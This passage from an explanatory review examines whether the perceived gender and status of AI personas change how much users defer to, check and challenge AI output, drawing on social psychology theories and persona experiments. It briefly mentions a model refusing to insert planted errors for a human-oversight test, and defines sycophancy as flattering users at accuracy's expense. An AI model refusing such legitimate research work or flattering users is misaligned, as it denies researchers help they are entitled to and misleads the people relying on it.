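# How the Perceived Gender and Status of AI Personas Affect User Deference and Oversight

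## What are an AI persona's gender and status, and what does oversight ask of the user?

An AI persona is the character an AI system presents to users through its name, voice, avatar, manner and stated role. A company can change any of these without changing the model that produces the answers. Researchers in psychology and human–computer interaction study whether such changes affect how people use the answers, and in particular whether they still notice wrong ones.

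Suppose an office manager asks an AI system to summarise a supplier contract. The contract requires 90 days' notice to leave, but the summary gives 30. In one version of the product, the summary comes from "Emma, your assistant", who has a light, friendly voice and offers to fix anything that looks off. In the other, it comes from "Marcus, senior contracts adviser", who has a low voice and a clipped manner. The contract and the text of the summary are the same in both versions, and the manager can find the error only by checking the contract. If the manager looks up the termination clause in only one case, the persona caused the difference.

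But Emma and Marcus differ in voice, job title and friendliness, so researchers who found a gap between them could not tell which difference produced it.

### The terms

A persona is feminine-coded or masculine-coded when it has cues, such as a voice, name, pronoun, face or style, that users tend to read as female or male. The system itself has no gender, though users may perceive one even if it communicates only in writing. Status is the rank or expertise that a persona appears to have relative to the user, whether as a tool, subordinate, peer, expert or manager. Much of it comes from the role label, the words used to tell the user what the AI is. An experimenter can describe the same system as a tool to some participants and as an "AI employee" to others.

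Warmth is how friendly and well-meaning a persona seems. Competence is how able and knowledgeable it seems, whatever its real accuracy. Marcus, for example, seems competent but has the notice period wrong. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Even a curt system can do this, and a warm manner doesn't prevent a system from telling users plainly that they are mistaken.

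The remaining terms describe what the user does. Reliance means acting on the AI's output, whether right or wrong, as a manager does by planning around the summary. Because the 30-day figure is wrong, this manager over-relies. Deference means giving way to the AI against one's own judgement, or without checking. The manager would be deferring if they half remembered 90 days but let it go because Marcus sounded sure. Error detection means finding mistakes in the AI's work, and researchers measure it against mistakes they already know about. Challenge means openly questioning, contradicting or refusing the AI.

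A person can do one of these things without the others. The manager might spot the wrong figure and quietly correct it, which is detection without challenge, or might challenge Emma over a figure that was right. The manager might also like Emma without ever acting on anything it produces. Oversight is the wider job of monitoring, checking and correcting an AI system and, if necessary, stopping it.

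### How commercial assistants present themselves in late 2026

Amazon labels four of the eight voices for Alexa+, the current version of its assistant, as masculine and four as feminine, according to Tom's Guide's *Alexa+ now lets you customize its personality*. The new default is "Feminine 1" (ArcaMax, 2026), so an owner who never opens the settings hears a feminine-coded assistant. The masculine voices are described as Friendly, Warm, Smooth and Calm. GeekWire's *Pick Alexa's personality* describes three optional styles, Brief, Chill and Sweet. When a user asks how things are going, the Brief style might produce "All systems operational" and the Sweet style "radiating pure joy!" Users can pair any style with any voice, so they can vary gender cues and warmth independently, as a careful experiment would.

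Apple has no gendered default voice for Siri in English. It dropped the female default some years ago, when it added two voices, according to Towson University's *Apple adds two brand new Siri voices*. MacRumors' *Latest iOS 27 Beta Expands Siri AI Voice Customization* (2026) reports that users of an August 2026 beta could choose among seven American and four British voices and adjust the pace and expressivity of each.

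OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* lists nine main voices with names such as Arbor, Cove and Juniper, and describes them without using gender words. Cove, for example, is "Composed and direct", and Ember is "Confident and optimistic". Users pick a voice at their first voice conversation. Many listeners will still hear a given voice as a man's or a woman's, because the label doesn't change its pitch. Other companies can also order a voice to specification, so a firm that wanted a female-sounding Emma or a male-sounding Marcus could have one. An OpenAI developer guide gives sample descriptions, including a "warm adult voice with a mid-range pitch" for a calm assistant.

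Cues to status are mostly verbal. OpenAI's newest agents, launched in September 2026, are called dots. The launch page, *Introducing dots*, shows them as colourful plush characters and calls them "an extension of you". In December, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* described them as "proactive personal assistants". This wording suggests a helper who ranks below the user, although the software has its own computer and keeps working between conversations.

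### What users now have to approve

When an assistant only answers questions, the user has to act on the answer and can reconsider before doing so. An agent takes the action itself, so the user's oversight also includes deciding whether to allow a particular email or payment.

Purchases are a clear example of what oversight asks of the user. In November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets dots pay for things on a user's behalf. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* that the user reviews the items, the total and the card before each purchase, then approves it with a check such as a fingerprint scan. The scan confirms who approved the purchase, but not whether they read the details.

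AI agents differ in how often they ask the user for approval. The office agent from the French company Mistral asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system, including an email in Gmail or Outlook, according to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*. Grok Bot, from Elon Musk's company xAI, takes most actions without asking. For the rest, it shows a card with the proposed operation and its inputs, according to xAI's *Use Grok Bot*. The user can allow the operation once or choose "Always allow", which saves a standing rule. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* states that actions that change something require human approval by default, though the person who builds the agent can alter this. The trend is towards fewer requests for approval. Constantin also reported that OpenAI expects users to eventually hand purchases over entirely, within limits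 on spending, categories or time periods.

ChatGPT Voice does not support spoken approval, so the user has to look at the screen and use the controls there. This separates the decision from the spoken conversation, where the persona's voice can influence the user, although the user can still tap without reading.

To approve well, a person must also be able to tell which decisions are their own and which belong to somebody else, however confidently the AI offers to make them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) makes this one of the conditions in its framework for testing how well people work with an AI assistant.

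### Why the rate of following does not measure oversight

How often people follow an AI's advice is the easiest thing to count in an experiment, but it does not measure oversight because it combines acceptance of good advice with acceptance of bad advice. A company's count of approvals has the same problem.

In a November 2026 study, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each participant saw 16 listings with advice from an AI, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right in exactly 75% of cases. The experiment did not use personas. The researchers varied how much of the AI's working the participants saw. One group got only the overall verdict. The group with the fullest display also got separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications,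 with an explanation for each verdict.

People who saw the fuller display followed correct advice more often than people who saw only the verdict (77.4% against 67.8%), but they overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). The AI was right 75 times and wrong 25 times in every 100 decisions, so the verdict-only group made 75 × 0.678 + 25 × 0.438 = 61.8 correct decisions per 100, and the fuller-display group made 75 × 0.774 + 25 × 0.354 = 66.9.

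| Per 100 decisions | Verdict only | Fullest display |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, person follows | 50.8 | 58.0 |
| AI right, person overrides | 24.2 | 17.0 |
| AI wrong, person follows | 14.1 | 16.1 |
| AI wrong, person overrides | 10.9 | 8.9 |
| Advice followed in all | 64.9 | 74.1 |
| Right decisions in all | 61.8 | 66.9 |

(Rounding accounts for differences of 0.1.)

The group with the fuller display made about five more right decisions per 100 but let two more of the AI's errors through. The total number of right decisions is a misleading measure of supervision on its own, because a participant who accepted every verdict unread would have made 75, more than either group, and caught none of the AI's errors.

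The gain from the fuller display reverses once the AI's accuracy falls below about 47%. If the same people, with the same habits, had an AI that was right only 40% of the time, the verdict-only group would make 53.4 right decisions per 100 and the group with the fuller display would make 52.2. People who simply follow the AI more often are worse off when it is unreliable, and they may not know whether it is.

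We therefore need to distinguish two kinds of reliance. Following reliance is a general readiness to act on the AI's output. Discerning reliance is acting on it more when it is right than when it is wrong. A rough measure of discernment is the gap between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. The verdict-only group followed right advice 67.8% of the time and wrong advice 56.2% of the time, a gap of 11.6 points. With the fuller display, following rose by more than nine points, but the gap was only slightly larger, at 12.8 points.

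Signal detection theory, which Peh and colleagues recommend for scoring checks of AI work, makes the same separation more precisely. It uses the hit rate H (the share of wrong items that the person rejects) and the false-alarm rate FA (the share of right items that the person rejects). The function z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity, the ability to tell right from wrong, is d′ = z(H) − z(FA), and pure guessing gives zero. The criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)], measures how reluctant the person is to object. On the car figures, sensitivity is about 0.31 with the verdict alone and 0.38 with the fuller display, both close to guessing. The criterion rises from 0.31 to 0.56, which means people were more reluctant to object with the fuller display.

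Across the study's four conditions, there were statistically clear differences in how people treated correct advice, but the differences for wrong advice could have been due to chance. When Mishra and colleagues pooled the conditions to isolate the effect of showing the separate verdicts, they found that people who saw them overrode wrong advice less often (35.8%, compared with 41.9% for those who didn't), a difference that was barely statistically significant.

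Showing people the separate verdicts changed their behaviour only when the verdicts agreed with each other. On those listings, it cut the rate at which people overrode wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%, even though agreement was, by design, unrelated to whether the advice was right. People treated an uninformative cue as confirmation, and a persona's name, voice or job title is also uninformative if it has no connection with accuracy. Testing whether people respond to it in the same way would require experiments that vary the persona.

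### Precision, recall and F1

A verdict on a car is a single yes-or-no decision, but a reviewer of a report or contract summary has to find the bad statements among many. Researchers often plant errors in such documents so that they know which errors there are to find. Peh and colleagues instructed a current model to state a falsehood about a test-taker's materials, but it refused in all five attempts, so they now use code to insert the errors after the model has replied.

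Suppose a reviewer checks an invented draft of 50 statements, 10 of which are planted errors. The reviewer flags 12 statements, and 6 of those are real errors. Recall is the share of the errors that the reviewer found, 6 out of 10, or 0.60. Precision is the share of the flags that were correct, 6 out of 12, or 0.50. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or about 0.55. The harmonic mean is low when either part is low, so a reviewer can't get a good F1 by doing well on only one.

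| Reviewer | Flags | Real errors found | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 12 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Cautious about objecting | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Flags everything | 50 | 10 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The reviewer who flags everything has perfect recall but has shown no judgement, so Peh and colleagues require a candidate both to catch the errors and to leave correct content alone. The reviewers in the top two rows have almost equal F1 scores, but one missed four errors and the other missed six. In a contract, missing two more wrong clauses may do far more harm than raising a few needless queries, and F1 does not reflect this difference.

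Comparing personas by the number of errors reviewers catch can also be misleading. For example, reviewers of Emma's draft might flag 20 statements and find seven of the ten errors, while reviewers of an identical draft from Marcus flag ten statements and find six. Emma's reviewers would have higher recall (0.70 against 0.60) but lower precision (0.35 against 0.60), because they also flagged 13 correct statements, compared with four for Marcus's reviewers. They would have caught one more error mainly because they doubted Emma more.

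## Why might people treat a machine according to its gender or rank?

Psychologists and sociologists have several theories of how people judge one another by cues such as voice and job title. These theories apply to Emma and Marcus only if users respond to software roughly as they respond to a colleague.

### Computers as social actors

The best-known argument that people treat machines according to gender or rank comes from the communication researchers Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*. They held that everyone responds socially to computers, "automatically and unconsciously". They argued that human brains evolved in a world where anything that behaved socially was a person, so a few social cues are enough to trigger the habits people use with each other, even if they don't believe the machine is human. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) used the psychologist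 Ellen Langer's word "mindless" to describe how a person follows a familiar routine in response to a cue without asking whether it suits the situation. Their examples included gender stereotypes, which Nass, Moon and a colleague had tested in 1997 with computer voices.

In the standard demonstration, which concerns politeness, Reeves and Nass gave 22 people a lesson on a computer that displayed only text and buttons. The computer presented 20 facts, gave a test and then displayed a message that it had done a great job. Half the participants rated the lesson on the same computer, and half on another across the room. Those who used the same computer gave higher ratings on 20 of 22 adjectives, and their ratings varied less. All of them were experienced daily computer users, and all denied having been polite to a computer. The effect was no larger when Reeves and Nass repeated the experiment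 with recorded voices instead of text.

Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested whether people who are polite to a computer are being polite to whoever wrote the program. They gave everyone the same interaction but told some people they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The two groups responded differently, which is hard to explain if people dealing with a computer already have its programmers in mind.

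Reeves and Nass accepted that people can treat a computer as just a tool, but thought that doing so takes effort and that people tend to stop when they are tired or distracted. If so, Emma's charm or Marcus's authority should sway a manager more on the fortieth summary of the day than on the first.

### Do the responses fade with familiarity?

Reeves and Nass also claimed that experience makes no difference, and critics have challenged this claim most. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* ("CASA" stands for "computers are social actors"), Heyselaar (2023) repeated the politeness experiment using the original scripts. In the original experiment, people who stayed at the same computer rated it 5.6 out of 10, and people who moved rated it 4.5. In the replication, both groups rated it 5.7.

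Heyselaar's explanation is that people respond socially to machines that are new to them. People who used computers daily in the early 1990s mostly wrote documents and email, so a computer that commented on its own performance was strange to them. On this view, people will stop responding socially to chatbots too, once they are used to them.

The replication is much the stronger study, with 132 participants compared with ten per group in the original. It rules out an effect of the original size, about one and a half standard deviations, but it could have missed a true difference of up to about a third of a standard deviation. Heyselaar also notes that people now assume computers share data, so some participants may have been polite on both machines. The experiment tested only politeness, and people who are no longer polite to computers might still expect one with a deep voice to be better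 informed about contracts.

*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) gives the usual reply to Heyselaar, that chatbots and language models are still emerging and send richer social cues than a desktop computer could. To argue from novelty is to concede Heyselaar's main point, because novelty wears off. The argument from richer cues is better, because a system that converses fluently under a human name will go on doing so however familiar it becomes. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) describes a middle position, in which people with enough experience may develop habits specific to machines and use those instead of the ones they learned with people. A gender cue could then still matter, but not necessarily in the way it does between colleagues.

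Even when the technology was newer, people did not treat machines quite as they treated other people. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) kept an interviewer's behaviour the same and changed only whether it was labelled a human or a computer. Participants did more to defer to, engage or appease the interviewer when they thought it was human. In Schechtman's study, participants had typed conversations with a scripted program, and those who believed they were writing to a person in the next room did far more to build a relationship. Findings about how people treat each other are therefore a better guide to the direction of a persona's effect than to its size.

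### Where expectations about gender come from

Alice Eagly's social role theory (1987) proposes that people see women as communal (kind, helpful, considerate) because women do more of the caring and supporting jobs, and men as agentic (assertive, decisive) because men hold more positions of authority. In 1984, Eagly and Valerie Steffen had tested whether people infer character from jobs by asking them to rate a briefly described man or woman. When the description gave no occupation, raters thought the woman was more communal and less agentic than the man. When it did, they rated male and female homemakers as about equally communal, and both as more communal than employees. If the same holds for software, a gender cue should have little effect when the job title is clear.

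Eagly and Steven Karau later added that people also treat such beliefs as rules. Many people think that women *are* less agentic, and some also think that they *should* be. Most people also think leadership calls for agentic qualities, as Koenig (2011) explains in *Are leader stereotypes masculine?* A woman may therefore face doubts about her ability before she leads, and disapproval afterwards for behaving as the job requires. Eagly and Karau call this account role congruity theory.

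Susan Fiske and colleagues' stereotype content model (2002) sorts stereotypes by warmth and competence. People tend to see a group as competent if it has high status, and as warm if it does not compete with them. Survey respondents rated housewives as warm but not very competent, and businesswomen as competent but not very warm. In 2007 Amy Cuddy, Fiske and Peter Glick linked these judgements to behaviour. People actively help groups that seem warm and avoid actively harming them, such as by harassment, but they neglect groups that seem incompetent. A group that seems warm and incompetent is therefore both helped and neglected. For an AI assistant, neglect could mean that a user never checks its summary of a contract against the contract itself.

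### From a visible trait to influence in a group

Status characteristics theory, which the sociologist Joseph Berger and colleagues began developing in the 1960s, explains how a trait with no bearing on a task can decide who gets their way. It applies to people who are working together on something they want to get right. The process has five steps:

1. Members notice a trait that differs between them, or one that they connect with the task.
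2. They bring in what their culture believes about that trait. Gender stereotypes, as Ridgeway (2001), in *Gender, status, and leadership*, describes them, associate greater competence and worth with men.
3. They carry the belief over to the task unless something shows it to be irrelevant. Nobody has to prove that gender bears on contract law, because the burden of proof lies with anyone who thinks it doesn't.
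4. They combine all the traits they have noticed into one expectation of how well each member will do. Traits closer to the task count for more.
5. The member with the higher expectation gets more chances to speak and kinder evaluations, and the others give way when they disagree.

The outcome then appears to confirm the belief, because the group has watched the higher-status member prevail. Correll and Ridgeway's *Expectation States Theory* describes this as one way that small encounters reproduce social inequality.

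In the theory's mathematical form, traits that raise expectations of a person combine as 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are their strengths, so each further advantage adds less than the one before. Traits that lower expectations combine the same way but with a minus sign, and the two results add up to the overall expectation of that person, e. The chance that someone sticks to their own answer after a disagreement is m + q(e_self − e_other), where m is the usual rate of sticking and q is how strongly status matters in that setting.

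In this example with invented values, masculine coding adds 0.2 to the user's expectation of the persona, feminine coding subtracts 0.2, the title "expert" adds 0.5 and the title "assistant" subtracts 0.3. The combined expectation is 1 − (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.60 for a masculine-coded expert, 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.30 for a feminine-coded expert and −(1 − 0.8 × 0.7) = −0.44 for a feminine-coded assistant. If the user's expectation of themselves is zero, m is 0.6 and q is 0.2, the user keeps their own answer 48% of the time against the masculine-coded expert, 54% against the feminine-coded expert and 69% against the feminine-coded assistant.

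Researchers usually test the theory by having two people in separate rooms judge ambiguous patterns. Each person makes a choice, sees a faked disagreement from a partner of supposedly higher or lower status, and chooses again. Because the patterns have no clear right answer, the method can measure deference but not whether anyone became better at spotting mistakes.

### Who persuades whom

Men are generally more influential than women, according to *Gender and social influence*, a review by Carli (2001). The gap is widest when women use a dominant style and narrower on subjects that people associate with women.

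Part of the evidence for the style effect comes from two experiments in *Gender, Language, and Influence* (Carli, 1990). In one, pairs discussed a topic they disagreed on. Women spoke more tentatively than men, but only when paired with a man. Tentative women had more influence over men and less over women, while a man's style made no difference to his influence. In the other, 120 people heard a man or a woman deliver an assertive or a tentative version of the same persuasive message. Men liked the tentative woman more than the assertive one and found her more persuasive.

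More than twenty years later, Bongiorno, Bain and David found nearly the reverse in *If you're going to be a leader, at least act like it!*. They had 167 people read a speech on climate change by a fictional Australian senator with a man's or a woman's name. The speech was either assertive or tentative, and the tentative version was full of "um", "you know" and "I think that". In a second study, 66 people heard a student advocate argue for a 25% rise in tuition fees. In both studies, tentative women were less persuasive and less likeable than assertive women or tentative men. Assertive women were as persuasive as assertive men, and men again did no worse when they were tentative.

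Bongiorno and colleagues think that attitudes changed between the two sets of experiments. They may be right, but their participants were also in a different country and, in the first study, were judging politicians instead of fellow students. The effects on persuasion were also modest (a partial eta squared of 0.04 in one study and 0.07 in the other), and the second study had only about eight people in each combination of conditions. In both the old and new experiments, tone mattered for women but not for men. If this carries over to software, a phrase such as "I'm not certain about this clause" would reduce a feminine-coded adviser's influence more than a masculine-coded one's, although the warning is equally useful from both.

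In three experiments published in 1998, Laurie Rudman found that evaluators judged women who promoted themselves to be more competent than modest women, but liked them less and were less willing to hire them. Men whose own results depended on the woman's performance were an exception to this backlash. In a 2001 study by Rudman and Glick, students chose between applicants for a managerial job. When the job description stressed social skills, they discriminated against an assertive woman because she did not seem nice enough, but did not penalise a woman who was both assertive and kind. Anyone who uses an AI system to get work done depends on its performance, much like the men who were the exception in 1998, so backlash may be weaker against software than ratings of likeability suggest.

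Gender cues can also influence people when they see only a picture on a screen. Wijenayake, Van Berkel and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Effects of Gender on Online Social Conformity*, gave 54 people a quiz on sport, fashion and general knowledge. After each answer, participants saw how seven supposed peers had voted and could then change their own answer. Software generated the votes and displayed the peers as grey squares, names, or male and female silhouettes. When most of the peers disagreed with them, participants switched to the majority's answer 39% of the time.

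The peers' gender had no overall effect, but both men and women were more likely to follow a mostly male group of silhouettes on sports questions, and women were more likely to follow a mostly female group on fashion questions. In the study's statistical model, replacing one female silhouette in the majority with a male one multiplied a woman's odds of switching her answer on a sports question by about 2.3. Yet a pilot test had found no sign that men knew more about the sports questions or women more about the fashion ones.

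When people switched answers on sport and fashion questions, their new answer was wrong 55% of the time if their peers appeared as grey squares, 61% if the peers had names and 59% if they appeared as silhouettes. Wijenayake and colleagues conclude that gender cues lead people into error. With 18 people in each condition, differences this small are weak evidence for that conclusion. The link between gender and topic is clearer and fits Carli's review.

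### Rank and silence in the cockpit

Aviation has the best-documented cases of people failing to challenge a superior. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents in which the crew's actions played a part. In 31 of them, crew members had failed to monitor or challenge one another's errors, and the captain was usually flying. The review covered only accidents, so it cannot show how often a first officer stays silent and the plane lands safely.

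In *Silence That May Kill* (2012), Nadine Bienefeld and Gudela Grote surveyed 1,751 crew members at a European airline, who said they had kept quiet in about half of the situations where they thought they should speak up. First officers and pursers (the senior cabin staff) were silent most often, and captains least. The main reasons were fear of damaging a relationship, fear of punishment and pressure to get the flight done.

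These people had noticed a problem but did not challenge it. Most of their reasons for not doing so don't apply to an AI system. Marcus cannot write a bad report on the manager or make the next month of shifts unpleasant. But time pressure still applies, as does the assumption that a senior figure probably knows better. Experiments with robots that give orders can test how much authority remains when the machine cannot punish anyone.

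### How accountability changes checking

A user may also have to answer to another person for accepting the AI's work. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on this kind of pressure in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that it makes people think harder and more self-critically only under fairly narrow conditions. Before making up their minds, people must know that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how the person reached the decision. When people know the audience's opinion, they tend to adopt it. If they learn of the audience only after committing themselves, they look for reasons they were right.

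If a manager knows the finance director will ask how they checked a contract's notice period, they have a reason to open the contract. They may have a reason to approve the AI system's summary instead if they know the director likes the new system. The persona's status could also matter, because an impressive title gives the manager an excuse to check less if the director accepts "our senior contracts adviser said so" as an answer.

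### What the theories predict

Suppose the contract assistant has three versions: a feminine-coded helper, a masculine-coded expert, and a feminine-coded expert with the same title and text as the masculine one. The social-actors account predicts only that users will apply whatever rules they apply to people, so it does not rank the three. It also predicts that users will soften their criticism of any persona that asks for feedback on itself. The other theories' predictions are below.

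| Theory | Feminine-coded helper | Masculine-coded expert | Feminine-coded expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social role theory | Users accept its support but doubt its judgement | Users follow it | Users follow it about as much, because the title outweighs the gender cue |
| Role congruity theory | Users are comfortable with it while it stays in a supporting role | Users follow it, even when it hedges | Users challenge it more and like it less |
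| Stereotype content model | Users treat it kindly and ignore it on matters of substance | Users follow it | Users follow it if it seems to be on their side, and resent it if it seems to compete |
| Status characteristics theory | Users overrule it most | Users overrule it least | Users overrule it at a rate in between |

All four theories predict that users will follow the masculine-coded expert even when it is wrong, so results for that persona do little to distinguish between them. Their predictions differ for the feminine-coded expert. Status characteristics theory predicts that an expert title always increases its influence. Role congruity theory predicts that the title can provoke resistance, though experiments on people conflict over whether an assertive or a hesitant manner provokes more. Under the stereotype content model, the feminine-coded expert might have as much influence as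 the masculine-coded one, or more, because an assistant that works for the user is not a rival and so might seem both warm and competent.

The ranking also depends on the topic. Status characteristics theory implies that a feminine-coded persona should have the advantage on subjects that users associate with women, as the female silhouettes did on fashion. It also implies that gender should matter little when a woman uses a feminine-coded assistant for a gender-neutral task, because both are perceived as female.

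The two theories' disagreement about the helper matters most for oversight. If users expect little of the helper and trust themselves more, as status characteristics theory suggests, they will reject more of its answers, both wrong and right. In signal detection terms, their criterion for rejecting an answer falls but their sensitivity does not change. If users instead neglect the helper, as the stereotype content model suggests, they will not check its answers closely enough to reject any, and the 30-day notice period will stay in the summary.

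## Is advice from a masculine-sounding machine followed more than advice from a feminine-sounding one?

People probably don't generally follow advice from a masculine-sounding machine more than advice from a feminine-sounding one. Around 2000, researchers at Stanford University found that people gave more weight to a computer with a male voice. Later experiments have mostly found no difference, a difference that depends on the task or the user, or an advantage for the feminine-coded machine. The best-supported pattern is that people rate a feminine-coded assistant as less credible when they associate the job with men. It is much less clear that this changes their decisions.

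Most of the researchers collected ratings, such as how competent a voice seemed. Some asked people what they would do, and only a few recorded what people chose after hearing the advice.

### The early experiments with computer voices

Nass, Moon and Green (1997) tested whether voice alone makes people apply gender stereotypes to a computer. A "tutor" computer taught forty people about "computers and technology", a subject associated with men, and "love and relationships", one associated with women. An "evaluator" computer with a different voice then praised the tutor's performance. The voices were recordings of men and women, and the experimenters removed every other hint of gender and misled nobody about where the voices came from.

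Participants' answers fitted all three gender stereotypes that Nass and colleagues tested. People gave male-voiced computers more credit for praise than female-voiced ones, and found their praise more convincing. They rated the female-voiced tutor as more informative than the male-voiced one about love and relationships, but less informative about technology. Afterwards, every participant said that male- and female-voiced computers were no different, and that applying gender stereotypes to a computer was ludicrous.

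These results are all ratings. The tutor taught facts, so participants never had to choose between the computer's view and their own. The experiment therefore could not show whether they would follow wrong advice from a male voice. The result about the two subjects is also a case of task fit, since the female voice was rated higher on one of them.

Reeves and Nass described another early experiment, in which participants watched six women with electronically altered voices. Lower, louder voices made the women seem to have more drive, reasoning skill and persuasiveness, even though participants could see that all six were women. This experiment also measured only ratings.

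Lee, Nass and Brave came closer to measuring influence in *Can Computer-Generated Speech Have Gender?* (2000). They used two plainly artificial voices, one pitched at 115 hertz to sound male and the other at 220 hertz to sound female. Participants considered a series of dilemmas, and the computer argued for one of the two options in each. People accepted the male-voiced computer's suggestions significantly more often. They also tended to find the voice of their own gender more trustworthy and attractive.

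Nass and Scott Brave returned to this kind of experiment in their book *Wired for Speech* (2005). In the version summarised on the blog The Petite Geek (2013), 24 women and 24 men considered six dilemmas, such as whether a student should ask the boyfriend she secretly lives with to move out while her parents visit. By this account, women agreed more with the female voice and men agreed more with the male voice. Those preferences could cancel out in a mixed group, leaving no general advantage for the male voice. The two accounts may describe the same experiment, but either way they are weak evidence that a male voice sways people's choices. The dilemmas also had no right answers, so the results can't show whether people follow a voice's advice when it is wrong.

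People often cite a story about the carmaker BMW in place of stronger evidence. In *Professor studies what cars can learn from drivers' words* (2008), a Stanford press release, Nass said that BMW had to recall a product because male German drivers would not take directions from a female voice. Other versions are milder. In a 2006 paper, Leila Takayama and Nass wrote that drivers had demanded a recall. Gendered Innovations' *Making Machines Talk*, which cites the 2005 book, mentions only that some users objected.

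All three versions trace back to Nass, who worked on the replacement voice, and none cites a recall notice or a news report from the time, so the story is best treated as an anecdote. Even if true, it would not isolate the effect of gender, because the voice's role changed too. Nass's team cast the new voice as a friendly, competent male co-pilot who could help in trouble but understood that the driver was in charge.

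*Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor* (Jones and Zellou, 2024) repeated the tutor experiment in a modern form and did not find the gender effects. Eighty-five students at the University of California, Davis, each heard ten facts about love and relationships and ten about computers, one set in a female voice and the other in a male voice. Amazon's commercial text-to-speech software generated the voices. The students then identified which of ten written statements they had heard, and rated the tutor's competence, knowledge, helpfulness and likeability. The voice's gender made no significant difference to their memory or to any of the ratings, on either subject.

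The method could still detect a bias about voices, because students who heard Spanish-accented voices rated the tutor as less competent, knowledgeable and helpful than students who heard American ones did. But Jones and Zellou could have missed a modest effect of gender. Their competence ratings leaned towards the old stereotype, with the female voice doing relatively better on love than on computers, though chance alone would produce a lean at least that large about one time in nine (p = 0.11). The study also didn't test whether students would detect an error, since all the facts were true and the test asked only which ones the students had heard.

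### Does the voice have to suit the task?

*Effects of "gender" of the computer on informational social influence* (Lee, 2003) focused on task type in examining when people adopt a gendered computer's answer because it seems more likely to be right. *Children's responses to computer-synthesized speech in educational media* (Lee, Liao and Ryu, 2007) tested 80 schoolchildren with male and female synthetic voices. According to Gendered Innovations' summary, the children judged female voices more likeable and credible on subjects such as cosmetics, and male voices more so on subjects such as football.

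Among adults, the match between an assistant's gender and its task may affect credibility only for feminine assistants. Videira and DeAndrea (2026), in *Gender and task alignment influences the credibility of feminine but not masculine AI*, asked people to evaluate assistants that appeared female or male and performed a stereotypically feminine or masculine task. Their measure of credibility covered competence, trustworthiness and goodwill. They found no overall preference for female assistants. Assistants that people perceived as very feminine had the highest credibility on feminine tasks and the lowest on masculine ones, while the credibility of masculine assistants did not depend on the task.

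Research on human speakers found a similar imbalance: an assertive or tentative tone changed women's influence but not men's. Status characteristics theory predicts a more even effect, in which masculine-coded advisers also lose influence on subjects that people associate with women. If Videira and DeAndrea are right, an office manager who thinks of contracts as men's work will find an assistant named Emma less credible than one named Marcus on a contract's notice period. The same manager may find Emma more credible on the wording of a condolence letter, even though the same model wrote both assistants' answers. The credibility ratings do not measure whether the manager would then check the contract.

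The task can also change which gender people perceive. Trinity College Dublin (2025) notes that people typically perceive ChatGPT as male, but that this can reverse when a description stresses abilities they think of as feminine, such as emotional support. An assistant may therefore seem very feminine partly because of its task, which makes it hard to separate cause and effect when researchers group assistants by perceived gender.

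People associate some tasks with a gender before they hear a chatbot's voice or see its name. Pinelli, Sarda and Bry (2023), in *How Can I Help You?*, described nine customer-service situations to 102 French speakers without giving the chatbot a gender, and asked which gender would best suit it in each, from 1 (male) to 5 (female). Some situations were meant to seem masculine, such as advice about saving money, and others feminine, such as finding beauty products. The average answer was 2.67 for the masculine situations and 3.42 for the feminine ones, which are both slight leans from the midpoint of 3.

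The gap was wider among people who scored high on hostile sexism, which is antipathy towards women combined with a fear that they will take power over men. Benevolent sexism, the belief that women are purer than men and need protection, made no such difference. A second study gave the same results. However, the participants received no advice themselves. Pinelli and colleagues told them to judge what would suit a customer, from the customer's point of view instead of their own. If hostile sexism has the same effect on real use, a small average penalty for a feminine-coded adviser could hide a large one among some users.

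### The user's sense of power

*Robot Gender and Design Influence Customer Choices* (Neuroscience News, 2025) describes an experiment by Lavi Peng, Anna Mattila and Amit Sharma of Penn State in which a robot's gender mattered only to some customers. The researchers asked 239 people to rate their sense of power, meaning how far they felt able to influence other people and their surroundings. The participants then imagined that a service robot in a new restaurant had recommended a breakfast burrito. The robots in the pictures differed only in colour, which was grey to suggest a man or pink to suggest a woman.

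Women who felt low in power found the grey robot more persuasive than the pink one and were more willing to accept its recommendation. Men who felt low in power showed no such difference, nor did people of either gender who felt powerful. Peng attributes this to powerful customers trusting their own judgement and relying less on what society expects.

The simple formula from status characteristics theory does not predict this result. It has people with low expectations of themselves deferring more to every adviser by the same amount, so the gap between masculine-coded and feminine-coded advisers does not change. For the gap to widen, people who feel powerless would have to use gender stereotypes more, as Peng suggests. Even then, it is unclear why this would apply to women but hardly to men.

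In a second study, 156 students met a real robot with a face on a tablet and then judged its recommendation of avocado toast. Men and women responded similarly to the male and female versions. All the faces were "cute", with round shapes and big eyes, and the Penn State researchers concluded that a cute design can neutralise the effect of gender. But they did not test any plain faces for comparison. They also treated students as a low-power group because students depend on their teachers, but some may have felt powerful enough to ignore the robot's gender.

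Neither study could show people accepting a bad answer, because both measured how people judged a recommendation in a scenario, and the choice of a burrito is a matter of taste. The finding would matter more if it held for office work, because a company that has its most junior staff check AI output may be relying on the people who feel least powerful.

### What people say they would do

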